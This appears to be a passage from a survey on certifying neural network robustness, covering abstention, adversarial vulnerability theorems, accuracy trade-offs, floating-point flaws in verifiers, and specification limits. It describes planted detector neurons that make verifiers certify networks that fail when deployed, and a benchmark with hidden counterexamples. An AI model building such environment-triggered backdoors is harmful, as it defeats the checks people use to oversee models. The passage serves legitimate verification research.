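The score $y_\bot$ is the highest a rival could reach if its score rose and the leader's fell as fast as possible, with the leader's fall added to the rival's score. Suppose every Lipschitz bound $K_i$ is 1 and the perturbation radius $\epsilon$ is 0.5. With scores of 3 and 1, $y_\bot$ is 2, which is below the leading score, so the network answers. With scores of 3 and 2.5, $y_\bot$ is 3.5, so it abstains. The method doesn't depend on Lipschitz bounds, or even on neural networks. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) points out that any classifier becomes globally robust if it answers only inside a region where it has been shown to be stable.

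A classifier that always abstains is also globally robust, so the accuracy lost depends on how often natural inputs fall in the strip. In experiments by Leino and colleagues on CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network classified 85.7% of test images correctly. Their network, trained for small Lipschitz bounds, classified 77.0% correctly before abstaining, and 58.4% correctly with a certificate at a straight-line radius of 36/255. The training lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, and abstaining lowered it by another 18.6. An attack succeeded on images that account for at least 7.8 of those 18.6 points, so a better verifier could recover at most 10.8.

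Abstention also lets an attacker stop the system from answering. If $\bot$ counts as an ordinary answer, the same limit applies again, and some inputs lie right next to the region where the system abstains. An attacker can push these inputs into that region. A Lipschitz certificate at radius $2\epsilon$ would prevent this for changes up to $\epsilon$, but fewer inputs have a certificate that large. Abstention is still valuable where a person or a backup system can take over, because it replaces a silent error with a visible refusal.

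### When almost every point is near the boundary

Abstaining loses little accuracy if natural inputs lie far from the decision boundary, but some kinds of high-dimensional data inevitably lie close to it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) prove this for points on the unit sphere in $n$ dimensions in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*

The squared coordinates of such a point add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about $1/\sqrt n$. If a classifier divides the sphere at an equator, nearly every point therefore lies close to the dividing line. A curved boundary doesn't help, because by a classical result, the isoperimetric inequality, no other region covering half the sphere has fewer points within a given distance of it. The theorem concerns a class $c$ whose answer covers at most half the sphere. A random member of that class is either misclassified or within $\epsilon$ of a different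 answer with probability at least

$$1 - V_c\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{n-1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\right)$$

where $V_c$ is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the sphere.

For example, if two classes each fill half the sphere evenly, then $V_c = 2$. A change of $\epsilon = 0.05$ is about 3% of the usual distance between two random points, which is about 1.57 along the surface.

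| Dimensions | Share of points misclassified or within 0.05 of another answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | No guarantee |
| 784 (handwritten digits) | At least 53% |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | At least 97.3% |
| 12,288 (64 × 64 colour images) | All but one in 3.7 million |

In this example even a perfect classifier changes its answer near almost every point, because the correct answer changes there too. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) avoid this complication in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* by counting only changes that lead to a wrong answer. They assume that the classifier already makes some errors and that the input distribution is concentrated, meaning that every set containing half the probability is close to nearly all the rest.

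The proof expands the set of errors in two stages. By concentration, if a set covers at least half of the 3,072-dimensional sphere, expanding it by 0.052 covers at least 99%. Suppose a classifier is wrong on just over 1% of points. Expanding the set of errors by 0.052 must cover at least half the sphere. Otherwise, the uncovered part would be more than half the sphere, and expanding it by 0.052 would reach an error, which is impossible because every uncovered point is more than 0.052 from any error. Expanding the covered part by another 0.052 then reaches at least 99% of the sphere, so almost every input is within 0.104 of an error, wherever the errors lie.

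Both theorems depend on how the data are spread. On a sphere with 3,072 dimensions and with $\epsilon = 0.05$, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues becomes vacuous once $V_c$ exceeds 74, which happens for any class that fills less than 1/74 of the sphere. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that photographs of one class vary in only 10 to 20 independent directions, so they probably fill far less than that.

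The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. For images whose pixel values fill the whole cube from 0 to 1, a similar theorem guarantees that the answer changes nearby in straight-line distance, but it is nearly useless for small changes to every pixel. A better proof would not remove this difference, because a classifier that checks only whether one pixel is above 0.5 keeps its answer under changes of up to 8/255 per pixel at about 94% of the points in the cube.

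High dimension alone also does not make classifiers easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height quadruples the number of dimensions, but it doubles both the length of the image vector and the straight-line change needed to fool the best possible classifier. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of photographs, which spreads each class more widely.

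Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether natural images are concentrated. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimated concentration from samples and concluded that it is not the main cause of adversarial vulnerability on the image benchmarks tested. Earlier studies had estimated that the data allow more robustness than the best models achieve.

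### The distance between real classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart image classes are. For each image, they found the nearest image of a different class, measuring distance as the largest difference in any pixel value on a scale of 0 to 1. The table gives the smallest such distance in each dataset.

| Dataset | Usual attack limit | Between training images | From a test image to a training image |
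|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for the last two datasets exclude a handful of faulty images, such as duplicates with different labels. In every row, the distance between classes is more than twice the attack limit, so the perturbation sets of images from different classes don't overlap.

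If members of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust to changes smaller than $r$. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves a member of class $y$ by less than $r$, the result is still less than $r$ from class $y$ and more than $r$ from every other class, so the answer stays correct. Leino and colleagues proved a related result, that for any finite set of inputs certified with local Lipschitz bounds, some classifier gives the same answers on those inputs and certifies them all with a single global bound.

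Building this classifier requires every possible member of each class. With only the training images, it becomes nearest-neighbour classification, which works poorly on photographs. The measurements also cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the full classes may be closer together, but they argue that close pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. The result therefore shows that the data do not require a loss of accuracy at these radii, but it does not show whether training can avoid one.

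Human vision is another reason to think that accuracy and robustness are compatible. People recognise the objects in these photographs and don't mistake a bus for an ostrich after an imperceptible change. But these changes were designed to fool networks. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, so nobody has tested people against an equally well-aimed attack. Human vision suggests that a far more robust classifier is possible, but it doesn't prove that one can be certified.

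### Three explanations for the loss

Robust networks still lose accuracy in practice. Yang and colleagues trained networks on Restricted ImageNet using TRADES, a form of adversarial training with a setting for how strongly to favour stable answers. Raising this setting from 1 to 6 increased accuracy under attack from 79.90% to 82.13% but lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 92.27% to 88.92%. Theorists have proposed at least three causes for this loss.

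The first is that some features predict well but are fragile. Tsipras and colleagues gave an example in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019). One strong feature matches the class with probability $p = 0.95$. Many weak features each have a mean of $\eta$ for one class and $-\eta$ for the other, with much more noise than signal. Together, the weak features predict the class almost perfectly, but an attacker who can shift each one by $2\eta$ makes them look exactly like those of the other class.

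A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. To do better, it must trust the weak features whenever the two sources disagree, and the attack makes them disagree in 95% of cases. If its ordinary error rate is $\delta$, its accuracy under attack is therefore at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

In one two-class example, a classifier with 99% accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. Yang and colleagues object that the classes in this example overlap, and that the proof needs an attack at least as large as the distance between the class means. Image classes are further apart than the size of a typical attack.

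Networks may instead have too few parameters. Bubeck and Sellke proved a "law of robustness" in 2021, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Consider $n$ points spread over the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, with random labels of 1 or −1. Concentration makes any single function with Lipschitz constant $L$ nearly constant over the sphere. The chance that it departs from its average by a fixed amount at one random point is roughly $e^{-d/L^2}$, so the chance that it matches most of the labels is roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions. One of them is likely to fit the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which gives

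$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to constants and logarithms. The full theorem also covers labels that are only partly random, provided that the network fits them more closely than the noise would allow without memorizing.

Fitting $n$ labels on $d$-dimensional inputs takes about $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$. With $p$ parameters, the network's Lipschitz constant would be at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so the bound for a network with 50,000 parameters is about 55. Lowering it to 1 would take about 154 million parameters. Real images vary in fewer directions than they have pixel values, so the number needed may be much lower.

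The remaining explanation is computational. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn. A robust classifier also exists, and a modest number of examples is enough to identify it, but any learning algorithm that uses the data only through statistical averages needs exponential time to find it.

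A robust classifier can exist even when no feasible training method would find it. Suppose each image contains its label twice, once as a faint change to one pixel and once as an encrypted message in large black and white squares. An attacker can erase the faint copy but not the squares, so a classifier with the 128-bit key would be perfectly robust. Decrypting with a wrong key gives the correct label only half the time, so 150 examples would almost certainly rule out every wrong key. But nobody can search through $2^{128}$ keys, and any feasible training method would learn to read the pixel instead.

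### What happened when networks and datasets grew

The explanations make different predictions about what would help. The table adds the shortage of examples that Schmidt and colleagues studied.

| Cause of the loss | More data | Larger networks | Better training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile features | Cannot remove the trade-off | Cannot remove the trade-off | Cannot remove the trade-off |
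| Too few parameters | No help at a fixed size | Help | No help at a fixed size |
| Computational hardness | Little help | Little help | Help only if the task has structure to exploit |
| Too few examples | Help | Little help without more data | Help if they generalize better |

On CIFAR-10, the leading network of 2024 is more accurate than Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network on both unchanged and attacked images. If fragile features set a limit, the 2017 network was far from it, because a network near the limit could gain robustness only by losing accuracy. A limit may still exist at higher levels of accuracy and robustness, particularly for attacks of size 8/255, where Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacks change a photograph so much that its label no longer fits.

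The evidence on network size is mixed. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, an adversarially trained network resisted the attack on about 93% of training images but only 43.5% of test images. It had enough parameters to fit the attacked training set, so its main problem was generalizing to new images.

Networks with a strict Lipschitz limit may be different, since Hu and colleagues report that earlier ones often could not fit even small training sets. On 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide, with about 16 times as many parameters, raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% and accuracy on unchanged images from 40.5% to 51.7%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not raise certified accuracy, though the law of robustness depends on the number of parameters, regardless of where they are in the network.

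On CIFAR-10, extra training images helped LipNeXt more than extra parameters did. This doesn't necessarily contradict the law of robustness. The law implies that more data makes a smooth fit harder for networks that memorize noisy labels, but having plenty of data reduces the need to memorize.

Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, to TRADES on the house numbers. Accuracy under attack rose from 54.37% to 62.41%, and accuracy on unchanged images rose from 91.85% to 94.10%. Dropout is a standard technique for improving generalization, so these gains again suggest a difficulty with new images.

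A shortage of training data could explain most of these results, but adding data brings diminishing returns. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) argue that robust classifiers that generalize well probably exist but are hard to learn. Brau and colleagues report that Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. At that rate, a gain of 20% takes 16 times as much data, and a gain of 40% takes 256 times as much.

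Such steep requirements are also roughly what we would expect if robust learning were computationally hard, so the scaling results don't rule out that explanation. They do show that more data improves robustness on photographs, whereas it would not help at all with the cipher. People learn to recognise objects robustly from far fewer labelled examples, though with years of unlabelled visual experience. This suggests that much of the requirement comes from current training methods rather than the task.

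## Whether the proof holds for the network as it runs

A proof that assumes a network computes with real numbers can fail for the program that runs, because the program stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds the result of almost every operation. For most inputs, the rounding error is far too small to change the answer. It can change the answer when two classes are almost tied, or when someone has built the network to exploit it.

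### Three numbers and a near-tie

Networks often run in single-precision floating point, which keeps 24 binary digits of each number. This format can represent 16,777,216, which is $2^{24}$, but not 16,777,217, so a computer that adds 1 to $2^{24}$ gets $2^{24}$ back. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order:

$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1$$

Double precision keeps 53 digits and gives 1 both times, but it has the same problem at $2^{53}$.

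Suppose this sum is the score of one class, and another class scores 0.5. Over the real numbers, the first class has the higher score, 1 to 0.5. A single-precision program that adds from left to right computes 0 for the first class and outputs the second. Errors in ordinary networks are much smaller, because one rounding changes a number by at most about one part in 17 million. They can still change the answer when the top two scores are close enough, and every classifier that gives more than one answer has inputs for which those scores are nearly equal.

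Programmers rarely fix the order of addition. A graphics processor adds parts of a sum in parallel, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images in a batch. It can also vary randomly between runs.

### Inputs that broke verified claims

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can find such near-ties. They used MIPVerify, the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, on two classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs. They dimmed each image until the verifier could prove robustness at one brightness but not at a brightness less than a ten-millionth lower. The smallest margin was then barely above zero, and the verifier located the input that produced it. Random changes to that input of at most 0.0000002 per pixel then yielded an image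 that the network misclassified despite the proof.

The test covered 32 images from each of the two datasets and five ways of computing the network's convolutions, for a total of 320 combinations. In 82 of them, the search found an input that the verifier had ruled out. The Winograd method, which is fast but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82. Because the images were chosen to lie at the very edge of robustness, these figures show what can happen when an attacker chooses the image to be certified. They don't mean that a quarter of ordinary certificates are false.

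CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the dimmed ones, so its loose bounds happened to provide a safety margin. Jia and Rinard overcame this margin by building their own network. Over the real numbers, one of its neurons stays barely off throughout the perturbation set, and the neuron's output is compared with a constant score of $10^{-7}$. CROWN proved the network robust, but rounding errors switched the neuron on and changed the answer.

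### Networks that detect their environment

Some verifiers allow for their own rounding by lowering every lower bound and raising every upper bound. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity prove that this is not enough to cover the deployed network. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in exact real arithmetic, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce, including those that occur only when additions happen to run in certain orders.

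A verifier's interval can exclude the value a program returns, as with the sum $1 + 1 + 2^{24}$ in single precision. A verifier that adds the ones first makes no rounding error, so its interval contains only the exact result, 16,777,218. But a program that starts with $2^{24}$ rounds away each 1 and returns 16,777,216. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the interval is already exact for the real-number sum.

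Szász and colleagues used this to build an attack by adding a detector neuron to a digit classifier. The neuron receives constant inputs and sums its weights, for example $2^{24}$, 1 and $-2^{24}$, which gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double. If the sum takes the value chosen as the trigger, a few further neurons shift every score to the next class. On the same test images, the classifier was right 98.11% of the time at the precision that didn't trigger the shift and 0.11% of the time at the precision that did.

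Three more detectors respond to the order of addition. The hardest to catch adds 512 ones, then $2^{53}$, then $-2^{53}$. In that order the result is 512 and the network behaves normally, but if $2^{53}$ comes first, rounding removes every 1 and the result is 0, which triggers the failure. The team ran the order-sensitive networks in eight environments that combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. With the same library and graphics processor, one network was right on 98.11% of images in batches of ten and on 0.11% one at a time.

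The team then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. The original classifier is robust on 97 of them at a radius of 0.1. The altered classifiers can fail on almost any image, so a practically sound verifier should not certify them on any of the 100.

| Detector | Environments that triggered it | Configurations misled |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
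| Order 1 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order 2 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order 3 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The misled verifiers reported about the same robustness as for the original network. None of the eight environments triggered the detector in the last row, so whether that row counts as a failure depends on which environments a guarantee should cover. Szász and colleagues say it should count, because it is hard to list every order a complex system might use. They concede that their huge weights are easy to spot, though an attacker could spread them over several layers. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such neurons. The danger is greatest for someone who receives a network from an untrusted source and relies on a verifier to check it.

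### The cost of covering every order

A verifier that uses intervals could bound a sum for every order of addition by looking for the orders that give the smallest and largest results. But there are about 34 million ways to add ten numbers, and simple rules don't reliably find the extremes. Starting with the largest number gave the smallest result for $1 + 1 + 2^{24}$. For $2^{24}$ and three copies of 1.25, however, it gives 16,777,222, while adding the small numbers first gives 16,777,220.

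Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the extreme order is NP-hard. Their evidence is a proof from 2000 that a similar problem, finding the order with the smallest worst-case error, is NP-hard when the numbers have mixed signs. They conclude that practical soundness is much harder to achieve than theoretical soundness unless the verifier can assume a lot about the environment.

The conjecture concerns the exact range of results. A looser bound is easy to compute, by a standard result in numerical analysis. If a neuron adds $n$ products $p_i$, then in any order the rounding error is at most about

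$$n\,u \sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i|$$

where $u$ is $2^{-24}$ in single precision and $2^{-53}$ in double. For 1,000 products whose sizes add up to 100, this is about 0.006 in single precision. For the hardest detector it is about 1,028, so a verifier that used the bound would have to allow for a result of 0 and could not certify the network. DeepPoly and DeepZ, two of the verifiers tested, already add an error term at each step, but they calculate it for their own order of addition.

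This safety margin is proven, but it gives up completeness, because the verifier returns "unknown" for near-ties and the allowance can grow from layer to layer, like the errors in the ten-layer example. It also assumes that the program adds the products directly, which the Winograd method does not. A simpler margin would be to verify a radius of 0.1 and claim only 0.09999, but Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, since a network can magnify its rounding errors by any factor.

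If the deployment environment is fixed, the verifier doesn't have to search over orders of addition. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier adds in the same order as the deployed program and follows its precision and rounding rules. The developer then has to know these details and may have to give up faster methods that vary the order. A new processor, library version or batch size can invalidate the proof.

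Another option is to verify the computer's floating-point arithmetic bit for bit. Some solvers can model this arithmetic exactly, but neural network verifiers have generally avoided doing so because it is slow. Solving the real-number problem with exact fractions does not give the same guarantee, because the proof would hold only for a program that also computed with exact fractions, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that did so.

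Whole-number arithmetic is more practical, because the order of addition doesn't change the result as long as the totals fit in the available bits. Floating-point hardware can imitate it by rounding each computed sum. For example, if all weights and activations are multiples of 1/16, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 1/256, so rounding to the nearest such multiple recovers the exact sum as long as the floating-point error is below 1/512. The developer has to train and verify this coarser network, and verifying quantized networks can be harder in theory, as noted earlier.

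### Rounded noise in randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can have these problems too, even though it needs no bounds on the network's internal values. Its theorem assumes continuous noise, but a computer adds rounded noise. A black image the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, with all 3,072 values equal to 0, is a straight-line distance of about 0.87 from a slightly lighter image with every value equal to 1/64.

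Suppose we add single-precision noise with $\sigma = 1$ to each value. The rounded result is always a multiple of $2^{-30}$ for the lighter image, but for the black image it is the noise itself. Floating-point numbers lie closer together near zero, so if the noise generator uses all of them, about one noise value in 240 is not a multiple of $2^{-30}$. Suppose also that a classifier answers A if it finds any value that is not a multiple of $2^{-30}$, and B otherwise. It answers A on all but about one in 360,000 noisy copies of the black image, and B on every noisy copy of the lighter one. With 100,000 samples, the usual procedure will probably certify the black image at a radius of 3.81, although the answer changes at a distance of 0.87.

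The repair is cheap. Image files store whole-number levels from 0 to 255, so the program can round the noise to whole levels before adding it. If $x$ is a whole number, then

$$\mathrm{round}(x + \eta) = x + \mathrm{round}(\eta)$$

The smoothing theorem holds for every base classifier, so it still holds when the rounding is counted as part of the classifier. The program has to draw the rounded noise with exactly the right probabilities, and the certificate covers only images with whole-number pixel levels. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the noise has a standard deviation of 127.5 levels, so rounding it should hardly affect accuracy. The base classifier must still behave in use as it did during certification, so the guarantee would not cover a network that detects its environment and changes its behavior.

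### Mistakes in the verifiers

Verifiers are large programs and can contain ordinary bugs. In the 2023 verification contest, Marabou returned "holds" for every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark, and no tool found a counterexample to any of them. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

*SoundnessBench* provides test cases with known answers. Its developers choose a random point in a perturbation set and train the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while using adversarial training to make the network resist attacks everywhere else. These aims conflict, so they train on attacks from several recent rounds instead of only the latest. They then discard any planted counterexample that a stronger attack can find. The benchmark contains 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and a verifier that returns "holds" for any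 of these cases is wrong. The tests exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, but a verifier that passes them may still have other bugs.

According to Kaulen and colleagues, every instance in the 2025 contest's version had a counterexample, so a tool could avoid mistakes by never returning "holds". The 2026 version has 60 instances, and five tools each proved 14 of them.

The 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues counts incorrect results for each of the 13 tools, but the count also includes "violated" answers that lack the required counterexample.

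| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had no entries. α,β-CROWN's single entry came from SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team had proposed. NeuralSAT had eight entries there and 86 on the sentence classifiers. Agate is an early prototype that received no credit for any counterexample, so many of its 955 entries may be correct answers without evidence. We therefore can't tell from the totals how often each tool issued a false proof, the dangerous kind of mistake.

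Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Suppose an output of 1 or more breaks the specification, and the network's largest output is 0.99995. One tool proves the property holds, while another submits the input that produces 0.99995, which counts as a violation if the judges allow a tolerance of 0.0001. Earlier contests allowed such tolerances, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct.

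For 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly, and they ran the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output also breaks the property exactly, the counterexample refutes any tool that returned "holds". If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives full points, but other tools' proofs stand, so a tolerance can no longer overturn a correct proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their run of the network is also subject to rounding, so the verdict on an extremely close case may depend on the software they chose.

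### Proofs that a small program can check

Counterexamples are easy to check, and a "holds" answer can be checked too if the verifier writes down its reasoning. For example, the earlier proof that the max network's output stays below 1.2 had two cases. With the ReLU on, a violation needs $x_1 \ge 1.2$, but the input set requires $x_1 \le 1$, and together these give the contradiction $0 \ge 0.2$. The other case leads to a contradiction in the same way. A checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover all possibilities and that each ends in a contradiction. It can do this with exact fractions and needs far less code than the search that found the proof.

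Isac and colleagues developed a verifier that produces checkable proofs in 2022. "Generating and checking DNN verification proofs", by Duong and colleagues, covers both tasks. Ladner and colleagues want the contest to require proofs for "holds" answers in the longer term. According to *SoundnessBench*, proof production so far works only with a particular verifier and can't be used to test most others.

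Such proofs can be very long, because a search that ends with a million cases leaves a million contradictions to store and check. Some robust networks probably have no short proof. A bound that a graphics processor computed as barely positive may also turn out not to be positive when the checker recalculates it exactly.

Users still have to trust the checker and the translation of the network into inequalities. If those inequalities describe the network over the real numbers, the checker will correctly confirm that the detector with weights $2^{24}$, 1 and $-2^{24}$ outputs 1, even though the single-precision program outputs 0.

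## Whether the property that matters can be written down

A proof covers only the property in the specification, so it can hold for the exact program that runs and still fail to rule out the failure people care about. People want an image classifier to give the same answer as long as the picture shows the same thing, and the specification approximates this with a limit on pixel changes.

### Pixel distance and meaning

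A handwritten 1 might be drawn as a white stroke 20 pixels tall and 2 wide on a black background, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels black and 20 white. The digit is still a 1, but the straight-line distance between the two images is $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3. Adding a white bar, 8 pixels wide and 2 high, to the left of the original stroke's top turns the digit into a 7, but changes only 16 pixels, for a distance of 4. Any ball around the original image that includes the shifted 1 therefore also includes the 7, so a classifier certified at that radius would have to label the 7 as a 1.

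Limiting the change to each pixel doesn't help. The shift changes some pixels by 1, the largest amount possible, so any smaller limit excludes it. But a limit of 0.5 still allows changes of meaning, because every image's perturbation set then contains the same uniform grey image. At that limit, no classifier can have certificates for two images with different answers.

Small limits keep the meaning intact but cover few of the changes an attacker might make. Cullen, Montague and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025) that an attacker need not use the defender's measure of distance. For example, a certificate for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel guarantees a straight-line radius of only 8/255, because the whole change could fall on one pixel. It does not cover a change of 9/255 to a single pixel, which hardly anyone would notice, and it usually does not cover rotating or shifting the picture.

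### Perturbation sets closer to the physical world

Engineers can instead describe a change to an image by its cause. A rotation depends on one number, the angle, so a verifier can divide the range of angles into short intervals. For each interval, it finds the smallest and largest value of every pixel and certifies the box of images within those bounds.

The MetaRoom benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, applies this idea to a robot's camera. Its designers used a detailed three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes to compute what the camera would see as it moves. The images measure 32 × 56 pixels and fall into 20 classes. Three tools decided 99 of the 100 instances, proving 93 and finding counterexamples for six. Since each box also contains images that no camera position would produce, a counterexample may not correspond to any real movement.

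The movements are minute, such as 0.01 millimetres in either direction or a turn of 0.00025 degrees either way. Covering a range of one centimetre therefore takes 500 certificates, and covering one degree takes 2,000. Covering every combination of the two would take a million, for one object seen from roughly one place.

Some changes have no simple formula, but a network can learn to imitate them. In another benchmark, a generative network takes a handwritten digit and a short list of numbers and draws a slanted version of the digit. The verifier treats this generator and the classifier as one network and certifies every list of numbers within some distance of a typical one. Six tools decided all 72 instances, 64 of them with proofs. These proofs cover only slanted digits that the generator can draw. They don't apply to real handwriting that slants in a way the generator never learned, and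 no proof shows how much of real handwriting the generator covers.

### What a user can conclude from a certificate

Suppose an image lies at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary, and an attacker moves it a distance of 1.5 straight across. The altered image is 0.5 past the boundary and may have a certified radius of almost 0.5. The certificate is valid, but it certifies a wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues call this "detection without distinction". Certified accuracy avoids the problem by counting only correct answers, but this requires labels, which a deployed system doesn't have for the images it receives.

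The certificate is still useful if the operator knows the attacker's limits. If an attacker can move an image by at most $\epsilon$, and the image that arrives has a certified radius above $\epsilon$, the original image would have received the same answer. In the example, a radius of 0.5 is too small to rule out an attack of size 1.5. Cullen and colleagues accept this argument, but point out that the original answer may have been wrong. They add that attacked images may tend to have smaller certified radii, but no theorem guarantees it. In their view, a user can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate.

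They also warn that attackers can use certificates to skip the certified region when searching for a change that fools the network, so they want only trusted people to see the certificates. This protects against outsiders, but anyone who has the network can compute the certificates themselves.

Practitioners also lack a good basis for choosing a method. Randomized smoothing needs many runs of the network, but these can happen in parallel and need little memory beyond the network itself, while an interval method needs a single pass that takes much more memory. Papers rarely compare running time and memory use on equal terms. The annual verification contest does so for bound-based verifiers but leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz networks. Even the radius is hard to interpret without knowing the data, since a straight-line radius of 2 might reach all the other images in one dataset and none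 in another.

Cullen and colleagues' broadest worry is that the word "certified" will lead users to neglect other protections, making certification "security theater". They accept that a limited guarantee still improves security, but think overreliance is likely. Their evidence about users comes mainly from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee for personal data that some organisations have used as advertising. How often people misread robustness certificates is therefore still an open question.

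The defenders' reply is strongest where certification is one step in a larger process. For example, a company could send every uncertified image to a human reviewer and use separate checks for rotated images. It would not have to assume that the certified answers were correct.

### Systems with a clear specification

The property that matters is much easier to write down when a network has few inputs, each with a physical meaning. The 45 ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance take five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and choose among five turn advisories. Engineers wrote ten properties for them. One is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The first four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which gives 186 cases. Of these, 139 hold and 47 fail.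 Each failure comes with a specific encounter that an engineer can examine without having to argue about whether it belongs in the perturbation set.

Even here, the properties cover only the advice. Whether the aircraft collide also depends on the pilots and on later advisories, so proving something about outcomes requires a specification that includes a model of how the system moves.

The cersyve benchmark does this for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Let $g(x)$ be the state that follows $x$ under the controller. The verifier has to prove two facts about a set $S$ of states:

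$$x \in S \Rightarrow x \text{ is safe}, \qquad x \in S \Rightarrow g(x) \in S$$

If both hold, a system that starts in $S$ is safe at every later step, by induction. This guarantee is much stronger than local robustness, since it covers every state in $S$ and an unlimited number of steps. Three tools decided all 12 instances, half of them with proofs.

The guarantee depends on $g$ being correct. In a related benchmark for a small flying vehicle, $g$ is a network its designers trained to approximate the vehicle's motion. Two tools decided all 80 instances, 68 of them with proofs. These proofs are about the approximation, and a real vehicle may meet a gust of wind that the approximation leaves out.

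### Certificates for text

Text has no natural counterpart to the five numbers that the aircraft networks take as input. Counting edits, like measuring pixel differences, doesn't reliably show whether the meaning has changed. Deleting "not" from "do not take these tablets with alcohol" reverses the advice, and a faithful paraphrase may change every word.

A specification can list the allowed replacements for each word. With five replacements per word, a 50-word film review has $6^{50}$ versions, or about $8 \times 10^{38}$. In 2019 Robin Jia and colleagues showed that interval bounds can cover such a set without listing its members. A language network represents each word as a vector of numbers, so the verifier draws a box around the vectors for each word's allowed replacements and passes the boxes through the network. The certificate doesn't cover changes in word order, added words or synonyms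 missing from the list. It may cover replacements that change the meaning, such as "cheap" for "inexpensive".

The safeNLP benchmark starts from whole sentences that either ask whether a chatbot is human or request medical advice. Its designers produced variants of these sentences by changing characters, changing words and having a language model rephrase them. A separate network, Sentence-BERT, turned each variant into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30 numbers. The specification requires a very small classifier to give the same answer for every point in the smallest box that contains all the variants of one sentence.

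It is easy to estimate how much such a box misses. With $n$ variants, a new one drawn in the same way falls between the smallest and largest earlier values of one coordinate with probability $(n-1)/(n+1)$. If the 30 coordinates vary independently, it falls inside the box with probability

$$\left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^{30}$$

This is about 5% for 20 variants and 55% for 100. Real coordinates are not independent, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that a proof over the box can miss many ordinary rewordings. The box may also contain points that match no sentence, or that match a sentence with another meaning. The GPT-2 certificates described earlier have a similar weakness, because they cover small changes to the model's internal values rather than a stated set of texts.

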